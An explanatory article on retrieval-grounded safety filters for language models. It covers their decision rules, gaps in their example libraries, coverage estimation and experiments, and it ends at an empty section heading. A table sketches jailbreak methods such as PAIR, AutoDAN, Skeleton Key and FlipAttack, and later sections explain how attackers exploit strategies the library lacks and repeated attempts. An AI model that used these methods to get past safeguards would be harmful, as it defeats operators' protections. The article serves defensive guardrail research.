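# How gaps in a safety library limit what a retrieval-grounded filter can catch

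## How a retrieval-grounded safety filter works

A retrieval-grounded safety filter checks messages for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It searches a stored library for entries similar to a message, then decides whether to let the message through. An entry can be a past attack, a description of how an attack works, a written rule, or a harmless message that looks dangerous. What the filter catches and what it blocks by mistake depend on what its operators have put in the library and what they have left out.

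Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around those refusals. A filter outside the model, which much of the literature calls a guardrail, adds another barrier. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, describes filters that check the prompt before it reaches the model, monitor the model's internal computation, or check the reply before it reaches the user. The survey defines a jailbreak against a guarded system as successful only when the filter allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content.

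Safety filters commonly use library lookup. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that widely used tools against prompt injection (text containing instructions meant to override the developer's) all rely on some mix of handwritten text patterns, a trained classifier, and a similarity search over past malicious prompts. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service offers embedding search with a lightweight classifier as an alternative to blocklists, which match only exact text. An operator supplies a few examples of an emerging problem, and the service then starts to detect similar content, according to Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*.

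### One prompt through the filter

*Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running program, as an example of a benign prompt. A retrieval-grounded filter first converts this text into an embedding, a long list of numbers from a trained encoder model that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists. It has already done the same for every entry in the library. It then compares the new embedding with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors. The value is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. A search index returns the closest few entries and whatever the library stores with them. In Class-RAG, a moderation filter from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) at Meta, each entry contains the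 original prompt, a safe or unsafe label, the embedding and a short explanation of the label. The last component uses the retrieved entries to decide whether to block or pass the new prompt.

Some designs add a step before or after the search. In Xiang and colleagues' filter, a language model first describes the strategy behind the prompt, and the filter searches with that description. The Python question becomes a neutral technical query about ending a process, without the word "kill". *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a relevance check after the search. Its filter retrieves up to 15 candidates, a language model judges whether each one applies to the prompt, and the filter discards those that do not.

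### Three decision rules

The simplest rule is a similarity threshold. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, give a clean version. Their library C holds only harmful prompts, and the score of an input x is its similarity to the nearest one:

s(x) = max f(x)·c, over all entries c in C

Here f(x) is the embedding of x, scaled to length one, so the product is the cosine similarity. The filter blocks x if s(x) reaches a threshold τ and passes it otherwise. Alanova and colleagues choose τ on separate validation data to catch as many attacks as possible while blocking at most 1% of harmless prompts. They use a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. If the harmful entry closest to the Python question had a similarity of 0.60, the question would pass. Since s(x) is a maximum, adding attacks to the library can raise it but never lower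 it. If τ stays fixed, the filter will therefore catch at least as many attacks as before and block at least as many harmless prompts.

Rebuff, an open-source detector, works in much the same way. According to *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), it takes the highest similarity among the 20 nearest stored prompts and comes with no recommended set of known attacks to load, so the operator has to find one.

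A nearest-neighbor vote needs a library with both harmful and benign entries. The filter finds the k closest entries and computes the harmful entries' share of the vote, usually giving closer entries more weight. With weights of one over the distance, the score is Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) / Σ(1/dᵢ), where dᵢ is the distance to entry i (1 minus the cosine similarity) and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful entry and 0 for a benign one. For example, the five entries nearest the Python question might be two harmful ones, at distances 0.40 and 0.50, and three benign ones, at 0.25, 0.40 and 0.50. The harmful entries then have 4.5 of the total weight of 13, which gives a score of about 0.35, so the question passes if the cut-off is one half. kNNGuard, which Ronchetti (2026) examines in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, uses this kind of vote with 13 neighbors from a library of 100 entries, half of them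 harmful.

If all five distances doubled, the score would still be 0.35. A voting filter counts a distant set of neighbors as heavily as a close one unless its designer adds a distance limit.

In a filter that follows the third rule, a language model reads the retrieved entries alongside the prompt and gives the verdict. Class-RAG gives two safe and two unsafe neighbors to a model fine-tuned for the task. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) retrieves passages from policy documents. One model then argues that a reply is dangerous, another argues that it is acceptable, and a third scores the debate. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a more loosely related method that has no separate judge. The retrieved examples, each showing a harmful request and a proper refusal, go directly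 to the model that answers the user.

The rules differ most when the library holds nothing close to the input. A threshold filter then passes the prompt, while a voting filter decides as usual. A filter with a reading model can fall back on what that model learned in training. Xiang and colleagues apply a threshold first and, if no entry clears it, send the prompt to direct classification without examples. If the relevance check in Choi and colleagues' filter rejects every candidate, the filter instead gives the judging model the two most similar ones, so that the model always has some entries to consider, whether or not they are relevant.

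### The contrast with a fine-tuned classifier

The usual alternative is a classifier such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, which is a language model fine-tuned on many labeled examples. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the classifier then works without the examples. Because its knowledge of attacks is stored in those weights, nobody can look up, add or delete an individual entry. To cover a new attack, developers collect and label data, then retrain the model. Suleymanov and colleagues call the delay between a new safety requirement and updated weights "alignment lag". Chen and colleagues estimate that retraining takes several days to weeks, while updating Class-RAG's library takes minutes to hours.

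A fine-tuned classifier has gaps too, in its training data. These are harder to find than gaps in a library, and they do not always cause a miss, because the classifier can learn patterns that extend beyond its training examples. Retrieval-grounded filters share some of this ability, since they all depend on a trained encoder, and Class-RAG's reading model is itself a fine-tuned classifier. When such a filter catches something its library does not cover, the reason may be what its models learned in training.

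### What the library stores

Attack instances are the most direct kind of entry. Alanova and colleagues store 13,811 English jailbreak prompts in their original wording, after removing duplicates and malformed text. Safety Context Retrieval starts from 50,000 plain harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Each instance combines an attack's topic, wording and trick, so the encoder may match a new prompt to it by topic or wording rather than by the trick.

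Other libraries store descriptions of attack strategies, which can apply to many harmful topics. For example, a request for a chemical synthesis and a request for help with fraud may both pose as academic research, and one entry describing that pretext can serve for both. Choi and colleagues sort strategies into eight families, including persuasion, role play, splitting a request into innocent-looking parts and encoding it as a cipher, with a ninth label for anything else. Their library is capped at 200 entries, but it may still cover more strategies than thousands of raw prompts that all use the same few tricks. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of coverage, which is the share of incoming traffic for which the search finds a relevant entry.

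A third kind of library entry is a written rule. CourtGuard's entries are sections of governance documents, and an operator changes the policy by swapping the documents. *SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a filter for AI agents that use software tools, has a language model write a prohibition from harmful examples and pair it with an exemption drawn from similar harmless ones.

That exemption serves the same purpose as a benign example, which libraries made up only of attacks lack. Class-RAG keeps almost as many safe entries (3,484) as unsafe ones (3,566). Choi and colleagues include benign cases in each entry. For example, one entry on persuasive requests about weapons lists the conditions for blocking and similar requests to allow, such as brainstorming safety protocols.

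### Four kinds of gap

A truncated library has the right kinds of entries but too few of them, as when an operator keeps only 200 of 1,700 examples to reduce costs. A stale library was once adequate but no longer matches current traffic, as when its newest entry dates from January and an attack now spreading appeared in March.

A library may also lack an entire harm category or attack strategy, even if it has many recent entries. One with thousands of role-play jailbreaks may have no prompts written in cipher, and another may cover weapons thoroughly but omit fraud. A library of strategy descriptions may not need an entry for each topic, and a library of topical rules may not need one for each strategy, so the two kinds of gap can affect different designs.

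In the fourth kind of gap, entries match the input in topic but not in form. For example, the library may be in English and the prompt in Arabic, or an attacker may have put spaces and look-alike characters inside key words. Entries and inputs can also differ in length. Ronchetti tests kNNGuard on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), using a library of prompts of at most 256 tokens.

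All four concern what is in the library, but a filter can also miss an attack for which it has a good entry if the search does not return that entry. The encoder may not process the relevant text. The standard one in kNNGuard ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, so a request at the end of a long document does not affect the search. Entries on the same topic as the attack may also fill all the available places and crowd out the one with the same strategy, or a relevance check may discard it. An operator who sees only the missed attack cannot tell whether the library lacked an entry or the search failed to return it. Adding another entry fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

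Chen and colleagues measure the search in Safety Context Retrieval separately. To calculate "retrieval accuracy", they check whether the four entries returned by the search belong to the same attack as the test prompt. For two attacks, accuracy approached 100% once the library held 8 to 16 entries on the attack, even among tens of thousands of others. Accuracy was lower for translated harmful requests, and they suggest this was partly because the library already held other multilingual prompts.

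### Attacks that recur in the experiments

Researchers usually test filters with published attack methods, most of which generate jailbreaks automatically. The description of AutoDAN below follows Wang and colleagues, and most of the others follow Choi and colleagues.

| Attack | General method |
|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request repeatedly, using the target's replies as feedback |
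| TAP | A branching version of the same search, which drops weak and off-topic rewrites as it goes |
| PAP | Rewrites the request with techniques of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority |
| ReNeLLM | Paraphrases the request and places it inside an ordinary-looking task, such as completing code |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to amend its safety rules, so that it answers with a warning and does not refuse |
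| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Collects strategies that have worked and retrieves suitable ones for each new request |
| FlipAttack | Reverses letters or words and has the model decode them |

AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack method, also uses a retrieval library. Its prompts mix many techniques, so they match no single stored strategy well.

### How researchers score a filter

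Suppose a filter checks 200 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, with these invented results:

| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Benign prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Also suppose that the model behind the filter refuses 10 of the 40 harmful prompts that get through, gives harmful answers to the other 30, and answers every benign prompt it receives. The common measures are then as follows.

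| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or true positive rate) | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| False refusal rate (also false positive rate) | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Attack success rate | 30 / 200 | 15% |
| Precision | 160 / 210 | 76% |
| Accuracy | 1,110 / 1,200 | 92.5% |
| Ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 320 / 410 | 0.78 |
| Guardrail F1, the harmonic mean of (1 − attack success rate) and (1 − false refusal rate) | 2 × 0.85 × 0.95 / (0.85 + 0.95) | 0.90 |

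Choi and colleagues use guardrail F1, while Suleymanov and colleagues report ordinary F1 and accuracy. The two F1 scores are calculated differently, so they should not be compared across papers. If the example had ten times as many benign prompts and the filter still blocked 5% of them, ordinary F1 would drop to 0.37, but guardrail F1 would stay at 0.90.

Attack success rates also count the model's own refusals as if they were the filter's. Choi and colleagues likewise count false refusals over the whole system, and their model refuses about 1% of benign HarmBench prompts with no filter. Alanova and colleagues calculate the success rate after filtering as a share of only the harmful prompts that pass the filter, which in the example would give 30 out of 40, or 75%. They warn that this figure can rise while the number of successful attacks falls.

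Many filters compute a score before classifying an input, and two further measures show how well those scores rank inputs across all possible thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing gives the share of harmful inputs in the test set, about 0.17 in the example. Chen and colleagues prefer AUPRC for Class-RAG because it suits test sets in which one class is much rarer than the other.

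AUROC doesn't measure how the filter performs at the specific threshold an operator would use. On English prompts from the dataset that supplied their library, Alanova and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83, but the filter caught only 25.6% of harmful prompts when it was limited to blocking at most 1% of benign ones.

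## What theory predicts when no stored example is close

A filter that votes among stored entries is a form of nearest-neighbor classifier. The simplest version copies the label of the single nearest entry. In the best-known result about these classifiers, published in 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that with unlimited examples, the simplest version's error rate approaches a limit of at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If the best possible classifier mislabels 5% of messages, that limit is at most 9.5%.

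Even the best classifier makes errors, because some messages are ambiguous. A message with embedding x is harmful with probability η(x), and the best classifier picks the more likely label. The nearest-neighbor rule copies the label of the closest library entry. With unlimited examples, that entry lies almost exactly at x, so its label is effectively a second independent draw with the same probability. The rule errs when the entry's label differs from the message's true label, which happens with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Where η(x) is 0.9, the best classifier errs 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbor rule 18%.

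Cover and Hart assumed that η is continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, dropped that condition but kept the assumption that matters most for a safety filter, that stored examples and new messages are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, any region where messages occur will eventually contain stored examples too, and the distance from a new message to the nearest one shrinks to zero.

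A truncated library has too few entries for that distance to become small, so the nearest entry may come from a region where η is quite different. If a library has no cipher attacks, adding thousands of role-play prompts will not bring an entry close to a cipher. An attacker breaks the assumption outright by choosing messages that are far from any stored entry. The result is also not useful for a library that contains only attacks, since the nearest label there is always "harmful".

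### When traffic differs from the library

Later work allows the two distributions to differ. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, let P be the distribution that supplied the stored examples and Q the distribution of new inputs. They measure the mismatch with a number γ, the transfer exponent, which is the smallest value for which

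P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · (r/Δ)^γ

holds at essentially every point x of the new traffic and every distance r. Here B(x, r) is the set of points within distance r of x, Δ is the diameter of the whole space and C is a positive constant. When γ is 0, every neighborhood gets at least a fixed fraction of the entries that current traffic would have supplied. A larger γ means that entries thin out faster close to some of the new messages. If part of the traffic comes from a region that P never reaches, γ is infinite.

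The error in excess of R* then shrinks in proportion to

(n_P^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_Q)^(−(β+1)/d₀)

where n_P is the number of old entries and n_Q the number drawn from current traffic. The other symbols describe the difficulty of the task: α is the smoothness of η, β is larger when ambiguous messages are rarer, and d₀ grows with the dimension of the traffic. The expression in the outer brackets works as an effective library size, counted in current examples. Taking d₀ = 8 and α = 1 for illustration, and ignoring constant factors, 10,000 old entries are worth the following.

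| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent number of current examples |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100 |
| 24 | 10 |
| Infinite | 1 |

At γ = 8, an operator could double the library's effective size by adding 100 examples of current attacks, whereas doing so with old material would take another 30,000 entries.

The mismatch is asymmetric. A library drawn from broad traffic can serve a narrow deployment because it covers the narrow traffic, but a library drawn from a narrow dataset may have an infinite γ on broad traffic.

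Kpotufe and Martinet also prove a matching lower bound for any classifier that learns from the same labeled examples, even one given the exact distributions of both sets of inputs. So in the worst case, replacing the lookup with a fine-tuned classifier would not close the gap. But the theorem leaves out whatever an encoder or language model has learned from other text, and it assumes that the same message always has the same chance of being harmful, which is false after a policy change.

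An infinite γ can exaggerate the problem. A single missing strategy that accounts for 1% of traffic makes γ infinite, although the library remains useful for the other 99%. For a filter's overall detection rate, it is more informative to analyze messages with and without a precedent separately, starting with what each decision rule does when there is no precedent.

### How each decision rule fails

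If the library stores only attacks, a threshold filter passes any message that isn't close to a stored example, so gaps in the library cause missed attacks but no false refusals.

The opposite design stores only normal examples and flags everything that is too far from all of them. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) discusses this rule as a method of anomaly detection and shows that its false alarm rate is exactly the share of normal traffic with no stored example nearby. If that share is 12%, the filter flags 12% of harmless messages.

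A forced vote can block harmless messages or let attacks through. When a message is far from the whole library, the distances to its k nearest neighbors are all large and often nearly equal. The neighbors then get nearly equal weights, and the score approaches the share of them that are harmful. Suppose that similarity carries no information about harm at this range, so the neighbors amount to a random draw from the library. With 13 neighbors, as in kNNGuard, the filter would block half of all unfamiliar messages if half the library were harmful, about 94% if 70% were, and about 6% if 30% were. These rates would be the same for attacks and harmless messages.

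In practice, the nearest entries are rarely random, because embeddings usually keep some trace of the topic. If a request about weapons uses a new trick, its nearest entries will probably be harmful ones about weapons, and the filter may block it for its topic alone. If a chemistry homework question contains the same trick, its nearest entries may be benign, and the filter may let it through.

The balance of labels in the library matters even when similarity is informative. *C-RAG* (2024), a theoretical study of systems that retrieve examples before generating text, gives an upper limit on the probability that the top search result has the wrong label. For inputs of one class, the limit is N(1 − r)q^(Nr), where N is the library size, r is the share of entries with the right label, and q is the chance that a right-label entry is less similar to the input than a wrong-label one. With 1,000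 entries and q = 0.5, the limit is about 0.001 if 20 entries have the right label. If only 10 do, it is about 0.97, which is almost no guarantee. If none do, the search is certain to return a wrong label.

A filter with a reading model relies on what the model learned in training, but the model still reads the irrelevant entries. *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation* (2026) reviews work showing that noisy or irrelevant retrieved text can mislead language models, an effect that experiments on safety libraries have also measured. Suppose a model would give an unfamiliar attack a 40% chance of being harmful, which is odds of 2 to 3. An irrelevant entry should leave those odds unchanged. If the model instead halves the odds for each of two irrelevant benign entries, its estimate falls to 14%. If it doubles the odds for each of two irrelevant harmful entries, its estimate rises to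 73%.

Class-RAG's fixed mix of two safe and two unsafe neighbors may help when no stored example is close. If the model gives equal weight to irrelevant entries of both kinds, their effects cancel out, and it classifies the input as it would without them. A search that returns the closest entries regardless of label doesn't guarantee this balance.

### Coverage and the two error rates

The overall detection rate is a weighted average of performance with and without a precedent:

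detection rate = coverage × detection with precedent + (1 − coverage) × fallback detection

Coverage here means the share of attacks that have a precedent in the library. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks with a precedent and 40% of those without one. At 80% coverage it catches 84% of attacks (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84), and at 50% coverage it catches 67.5%. Each percentage point of lost coverage lowers detection by 0.55 points, because the two rates differ by 55 points.

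False refusals follow the same formula, with coverage of benign traffic in place of coverage of attacks. These two coverage rates can differ widely, since a library may cover most known attacks but very little of what ordinary users ask. Suppose the filter blocks 1% of benign messages that have a precedent in the library and 10% of those that do not. Its false refusal rate is then 2.8% if benign coverage is 80%, and 5.5% if it is 50%.

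The fallback rates depend on the design. The next table compares three fallbacks, with the same rates as before for messages with a precedent and equal coverage of harmful and benign traffic.

| Fallback | Detection at 80% coverage | Detection at 50% coverage | Detection if all attacks lack a precedent | False refusals at 80% coverage | False refusals at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 76% | 47.5% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
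| Model's own judgment | 84% | 67.5% | 40% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Block | 96% | 97.5% | 100% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

With a blocking fallback, the filter blocks every input that has no close stored example, so the detection rate rises as coverage falls. A high detection rate is therefore not evidence of a good library unless the false refusal rate is also known. With a passing fallback, lower coverage reduces both rates, so the filter can perform well on harmless traffic while missing most attacks.

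The formula is exact, but its terms change when an operator changes the library. Removing entries lowers coverage and may also weaken detection on the messages that remain covered, since they have fewer or more distant precedents. Coverage is also a matter of degree. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which studies machine learning on sensor data, counts a situation as supported only if the training data contain at least a chosen number of examples of it. A similar threshold may suit safety libraries, since Safety Context Retrieval needed several entries on an attack before its search became reliable.

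### Estimating the unseen share from past attacks

An operator can measure detection with a precedent on known attacks, and estimate fallback detection by withholding some strategies from the library. Coverage is harder, because it depends on attacks that have not yet appeared. The classical tool is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing's team devised while breaking the Enigma cipher and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen:

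unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose an operator has recorded 200 attacks and sorted them by strategy, and 14 of the strategies appear only once. The estimated share of attack traffic that uses strategies missing from the record is then 14/200, or about 7%. The calculation does not use the total number of strategies.

We can see why this works by removing one attack from the record and checking whether its strategy still appears among the other 199. It is missing only if that attack was the sole example of its strategy. This is true of 14 of the 200 attacks, so if the next attack comes from the same source, the chance that its strategy is new should be about 7%. If the library holds an entry for every recorded strategy, and the search finds it, coverage is about 93%.

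With only 200 attacks, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, or a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points for 200 observations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound by McAllester and Ortiz under which, with 95% confidence, the estimate from 200 observations is within 36 points of the truth. Narrowing that margin to 5 points takes a little over 10,000 observations. An estimate of zero calls for particular caution, because *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can get the ratio of estimated to true unseen share right for every distribution, however much data it has.

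The estimate also depends on how the operator defines a strategy. With eight broad families, nearly every attack belongs to a known kind, while a finer scheme produces more singletons and a higher estimate. Maurer uses distance instead of categories, so the estimate is the share of recorded points that lie farther than r from every other recorded point. This closely matches how a threshold filter works, but the guarantee is weaker, with a typical error of at most √(7/n), or 19 percentage points for 200 attacks.

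In many dimensions, coverage by distance can also change abruptly. Maurer constructs a case in which a sample covers almost nothing until it includes one central point, and then covers everything. Something similar can happen with embeddings. Suppose the attacks in a family have a cosine similarity of 0.56 to one another but 0.75 to one generic example of the trick. At a threshold of 0.66, no recorded attack covers any other, but adding the generic example to the library covers the whole family. The filter would also block harmless messages close to that example.

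In *Good-Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies how to estimate the share of traffic that falls near examples seen exactly k times, and proves that overlap between the examples' neighborhoods does not worsen the order of the worst-case error. With k = 1, an operator could use this estimate to find how much traffic lies near attacks recorded only once, and so how much coverage depends on a single record.

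Many operators will want to recheck the estimate as attacks arrive and stop collecting when it looks low enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence bound, because stopping at a favorable moment selects for lucky results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the operator checks it. The method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new failure is below some level u. The balance grows a little after each observation without a new failure and shrinks sharply after each new failure, so a large balance is evidence that the chance is below u.

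In a test on real coding-agent sessions, with 538 categories of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure. Few safety filter operators will have that many reliably labeled attacks.

If a filter's own records contain only attacks it caught, they also underrepresent the missing strategies they are meant to reveal. Li and colleagues face the same problem when an automated judge labels failures, and they require every true failure to have some chance of a reliable check. For a filter, this would mean reviewing a random sample of the traffic it passed.

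### When attackers choose what is unseen

All these estimates concern average coverage and assume that future attacks resemble past ones. An attacker who finds a strategy with no precedent can use it every time, making the unseen share of that attacker's attempts 100%, even if the share estimated from the record is still 7%. In the earlier example, the expected detection rate at 93% coverage is about 91%, but an attacker who uses only uncovered strategies is detected at the fallback rate of 40%. That rate is the same at any coverage below 100%. If a fifth of attacks came from such people and the rest followed the old pattern, overall detection would be about 81%.

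Repeated attempts widen the difference. If the filter has a 40% chance of detecting each prompt, independently of the others, an attacker who tries three prompts gets at least one past it about 94% of the time. With a 95% chance of detection, that drops to about 14%. These are not attack success rates, because the model behind the filter may still refuse.

Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test and deployment traffic if the ratio between the two is known and bounded. For example, an operator who knows that persuasion attacks have doubled can give recorded examples of them more weight. Reweighting cannot correct for a strategy with no recorded examples. Li and colleagues also write that "the problem would be hopeless" if the rate of new failures could change arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

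Estimating the worst case instead of the average still assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries to predict how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries is to produce a harmful behavior. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the test and deployment queries came from the same generated pool. The method therefore predicts the extremes of familiar traffic, and someone deliberately searching for gaps can find queries outside that range.

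*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) examines what a classifier can guarantee when an adversary may choose any test inputs. A classifier that must label every input can guarantee very little, because inputs far from the training data may have labels that nobody could predict from it, and an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it indefinitely. A classifier that may abstain can keep its error rate low, but it can promise to abstain rarely only on traffic like its training data. On other traffic, the abstention rate is at most the familiar rate plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no overlap. If a filter abstains on 2% of familiar messages and the distance is 0.3, it could abstain on up to 32% of the new ones. When abstaining means blocking, some of those abstentions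 will be false refusals.

Their method also needs to see unlabeled incoming inputs as a group. A single message may look ordinary, while hundreds of near-copies in a region with no training examples are suspicious together. A filter that judges each message separately cannot detect such a cluster. An operator can find it by searching the day's traffic for dense groups with no similar stored example, but only after the first messages have gone through.

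## Experiments that shrink or mismatch the library

The most direct way to check these predictions is to change only a filter's library and measure again. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with Class-RAG, Meta's moderation filter. They tried a library from a dataset that didn't match the test data, then added between 212 and 1,691 entries from datasets that did. Separately, they tested the filter with no entries. Class-RAG used Llama 3 8B, which is now an old language model, but later work has repeated parts of the experiment with other designs, and with libraries that differ from the traffic in length or language.

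### A library from the wrong dataset

Class-RAG's test prompts are requests to image generators, so the experiments measure how well it recognizes harmful topics, and we can learn little about jailbreaks from them. Its training data come from CoPro, a dataset in which every prompt belongs to a named concept. For each concept, Chen and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings, to sort the safe prompts into seven clusters and the unsafe prompts into another seven. They stored the most central prompt of each cluster, which gave a library of 7,050 entries. Then they fine-tuned the language model on CoPro's 61,128 training prompts, each shown with its four retrieved entries. The filter's score is the probability that the model's single output token is "unsafe".

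On CoPro's test set, Class-RAG reaches a perfect AUPRC of 1.000, and so does the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. The library can therefore only make a visible difference on less familiar prompts, which two other datasets supply. Unsafe Diffusion (UD) has 1,008 test prompts, which Chen and colleagues think resemble CoPro's. I2P++ has 20,879 and combines the unsafe prompts from the I2P collection with captions of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Chen and colleagues assume the captions are all safe.

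I2P++ combines 4,703 I2P prompts with 25,014 COCO captions, for a total of 29,717 prompts, including the 30% set aside for validation. About 16% of the prompts are therefore unsafe, so the chance level of AUPRC is about 0.16.

To build a matching library, Chen and colleagues clustered the validation prompts from I2P++ and UD and kept 991 safe and 700 unsafe entries. They added these to the CoPro library without retraining the model.

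| Filter | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on UD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on CoPro without retrieval | 0.165 | 0.867 |
| WPIE, a small moderation classifier | 0.361 | 0.949 |
| Class-RAG with the CoPro library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Class-RAG with the CoPro library and 1,691 matching entries | 0.791 | 0.985 |

On I2P++, the fine-tuned model without retrieval does no better than chance. Class-RAG with the mismatched CoPro library does only slightly better, and it scores below a much smaller classifier. Adding entries that match I2P++ raises Class-RAG's AUPRC from 0.229 to 0.791. On UD, where the CoPro library was already a reasonable match, adding matching entries raises AUPRC by only 0.068.

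The gain on I2P++ probably overstates how much the same number of entries would help in practice. I2P++ takes all its unsafe prompts from one source and all its safe prompts from another. A model given two photo captions labeled safe and two I2P prompts labeled unsafe can score well by telling the two sources apart, even if it can't detect harm. AUPRC scores also don't provide the detection and false refusal rates that the coverage formula needs.

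Operators rarely have a validation set that matches their own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a later filter, fills its library automatically by searching the model-sharing site Hugging Face for datasets with jailbreak-related titles. This produced a library of about 2,400 prompts for the main experiments. Such a library probably matches research benchmarks better than it matches real traffic, because the benchmarks draw on the same public datasets.

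### Fewer entries of the right kind

Chen and colleagues also shrank the set of matching entries by clustering it again into fewer groups and keeping one entry from each. The averages below cover the plain prompts in each test set and eight altered copies of them, with changes such as typos, split words or look-alike characters.

| Matching entries added | I2P++, plain prompts | I2P++, average of nine versions | UD, average of nine versions |
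|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

(Another table in their paper prints 0.912 as the I2P++ average with all 1,691 entries. This is evidently a mistake, since the nine rows above it average about 0.68.)

The first 212 entries bring 60% of the total improvement on I2P++. Each later doubling adds less than those entries did, but the last one still adds 0.100, more than the previous two combined. Chen and colleagues conclude that performance consistently improves with library size, which is true of the averages but not of every version of the test. With split words, for example, the score drops from 0.525 to 0.486 when the library grows from 425 to 850 entries. They give no margins of error, so some of this unevenness may be noise.

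Class-RAG's size experiment shrinks the library by clustering, which keeps one entry from each region of the original, so the smaller library covers nearly the same range of content more thinly. Suppose a library has 40 entries on weapons and 8 on fraud. Clustering it down to an eighth of its size might leave five on weapons and one on fraud, while an operator who deletes the fraud entries leaves none. In Kpotufe and Martinet's terms, clustering reduces the number of entries, while deleting a category can make the transfer exponent infinite. The experiment therefore measures the effect of density and gives no estimate of the damage from a missing category. An operator who trims a library by deleting the oldest entries should expect a larger loss than the table suggests.

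*HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second measurement of density. This newer filter leaves the encoder unchanged and stores cluster centers, which are averages of many embeddings. It compares an input's ten nearest safe centers with its ten nearest unsafe ones. Each benchmark gets its own library, built from that benchmark's labeled data, so the entries always match the traffic.

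| Benchmark | AUROC with 30 centers per label | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, toxic messages | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| ToxicChat, jailbreaks | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| BeaverTails | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| HarmBench | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| XSTest | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.625 |

Thirty centers per label work nearly as well as 300 on most of these tests. The jailbreak row is weaker evidence for this because the training data contain only 95 jailbreaks, which limits the largest library to 95 harmful entries. Scores on XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar words, fall as the library grows. WildGuard, a fine-tuned classifier, scores 0.982 on the same prompts, so the text contains enough information to tell the two kinds of request apart. But the encoder places them too close together for a similarity search to separate them.

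Li, Liu and colleagues also varied the share of toxic messages in the data that supplied the library, but kept the test set the same. They measured the false refusal rate at the threshold that catches 90% of toxic messages, and compared HoloAegis with a simple filter that applies a cosine threshold to the raw toxic examples.

| Toxic share of the source data | HoloAegis: AUROC | HoloAegis: false refusals | Simple threshold filter: AUROC | Simple threshold filter: false refusals |
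|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.955 | 10.8% | 0.904 | 34.7% |
| 5% | 0.952 | 10.9% | 0.888 | 42.9% |
| 1% | 0.931 | 21.0% | 0.843 | 56.0% |

HoloAegis's AUROC falls by only 0.024 between the first row and the last, but its false refusal rate nearly doubles. With the simple filter, a shortage of attacks in the library can lead to false refusals even when the library has no benign entries, because the filter blocks more harmless messages if the operator lowers the threshold to restore the detection rate.

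### Replacing entries without adding any

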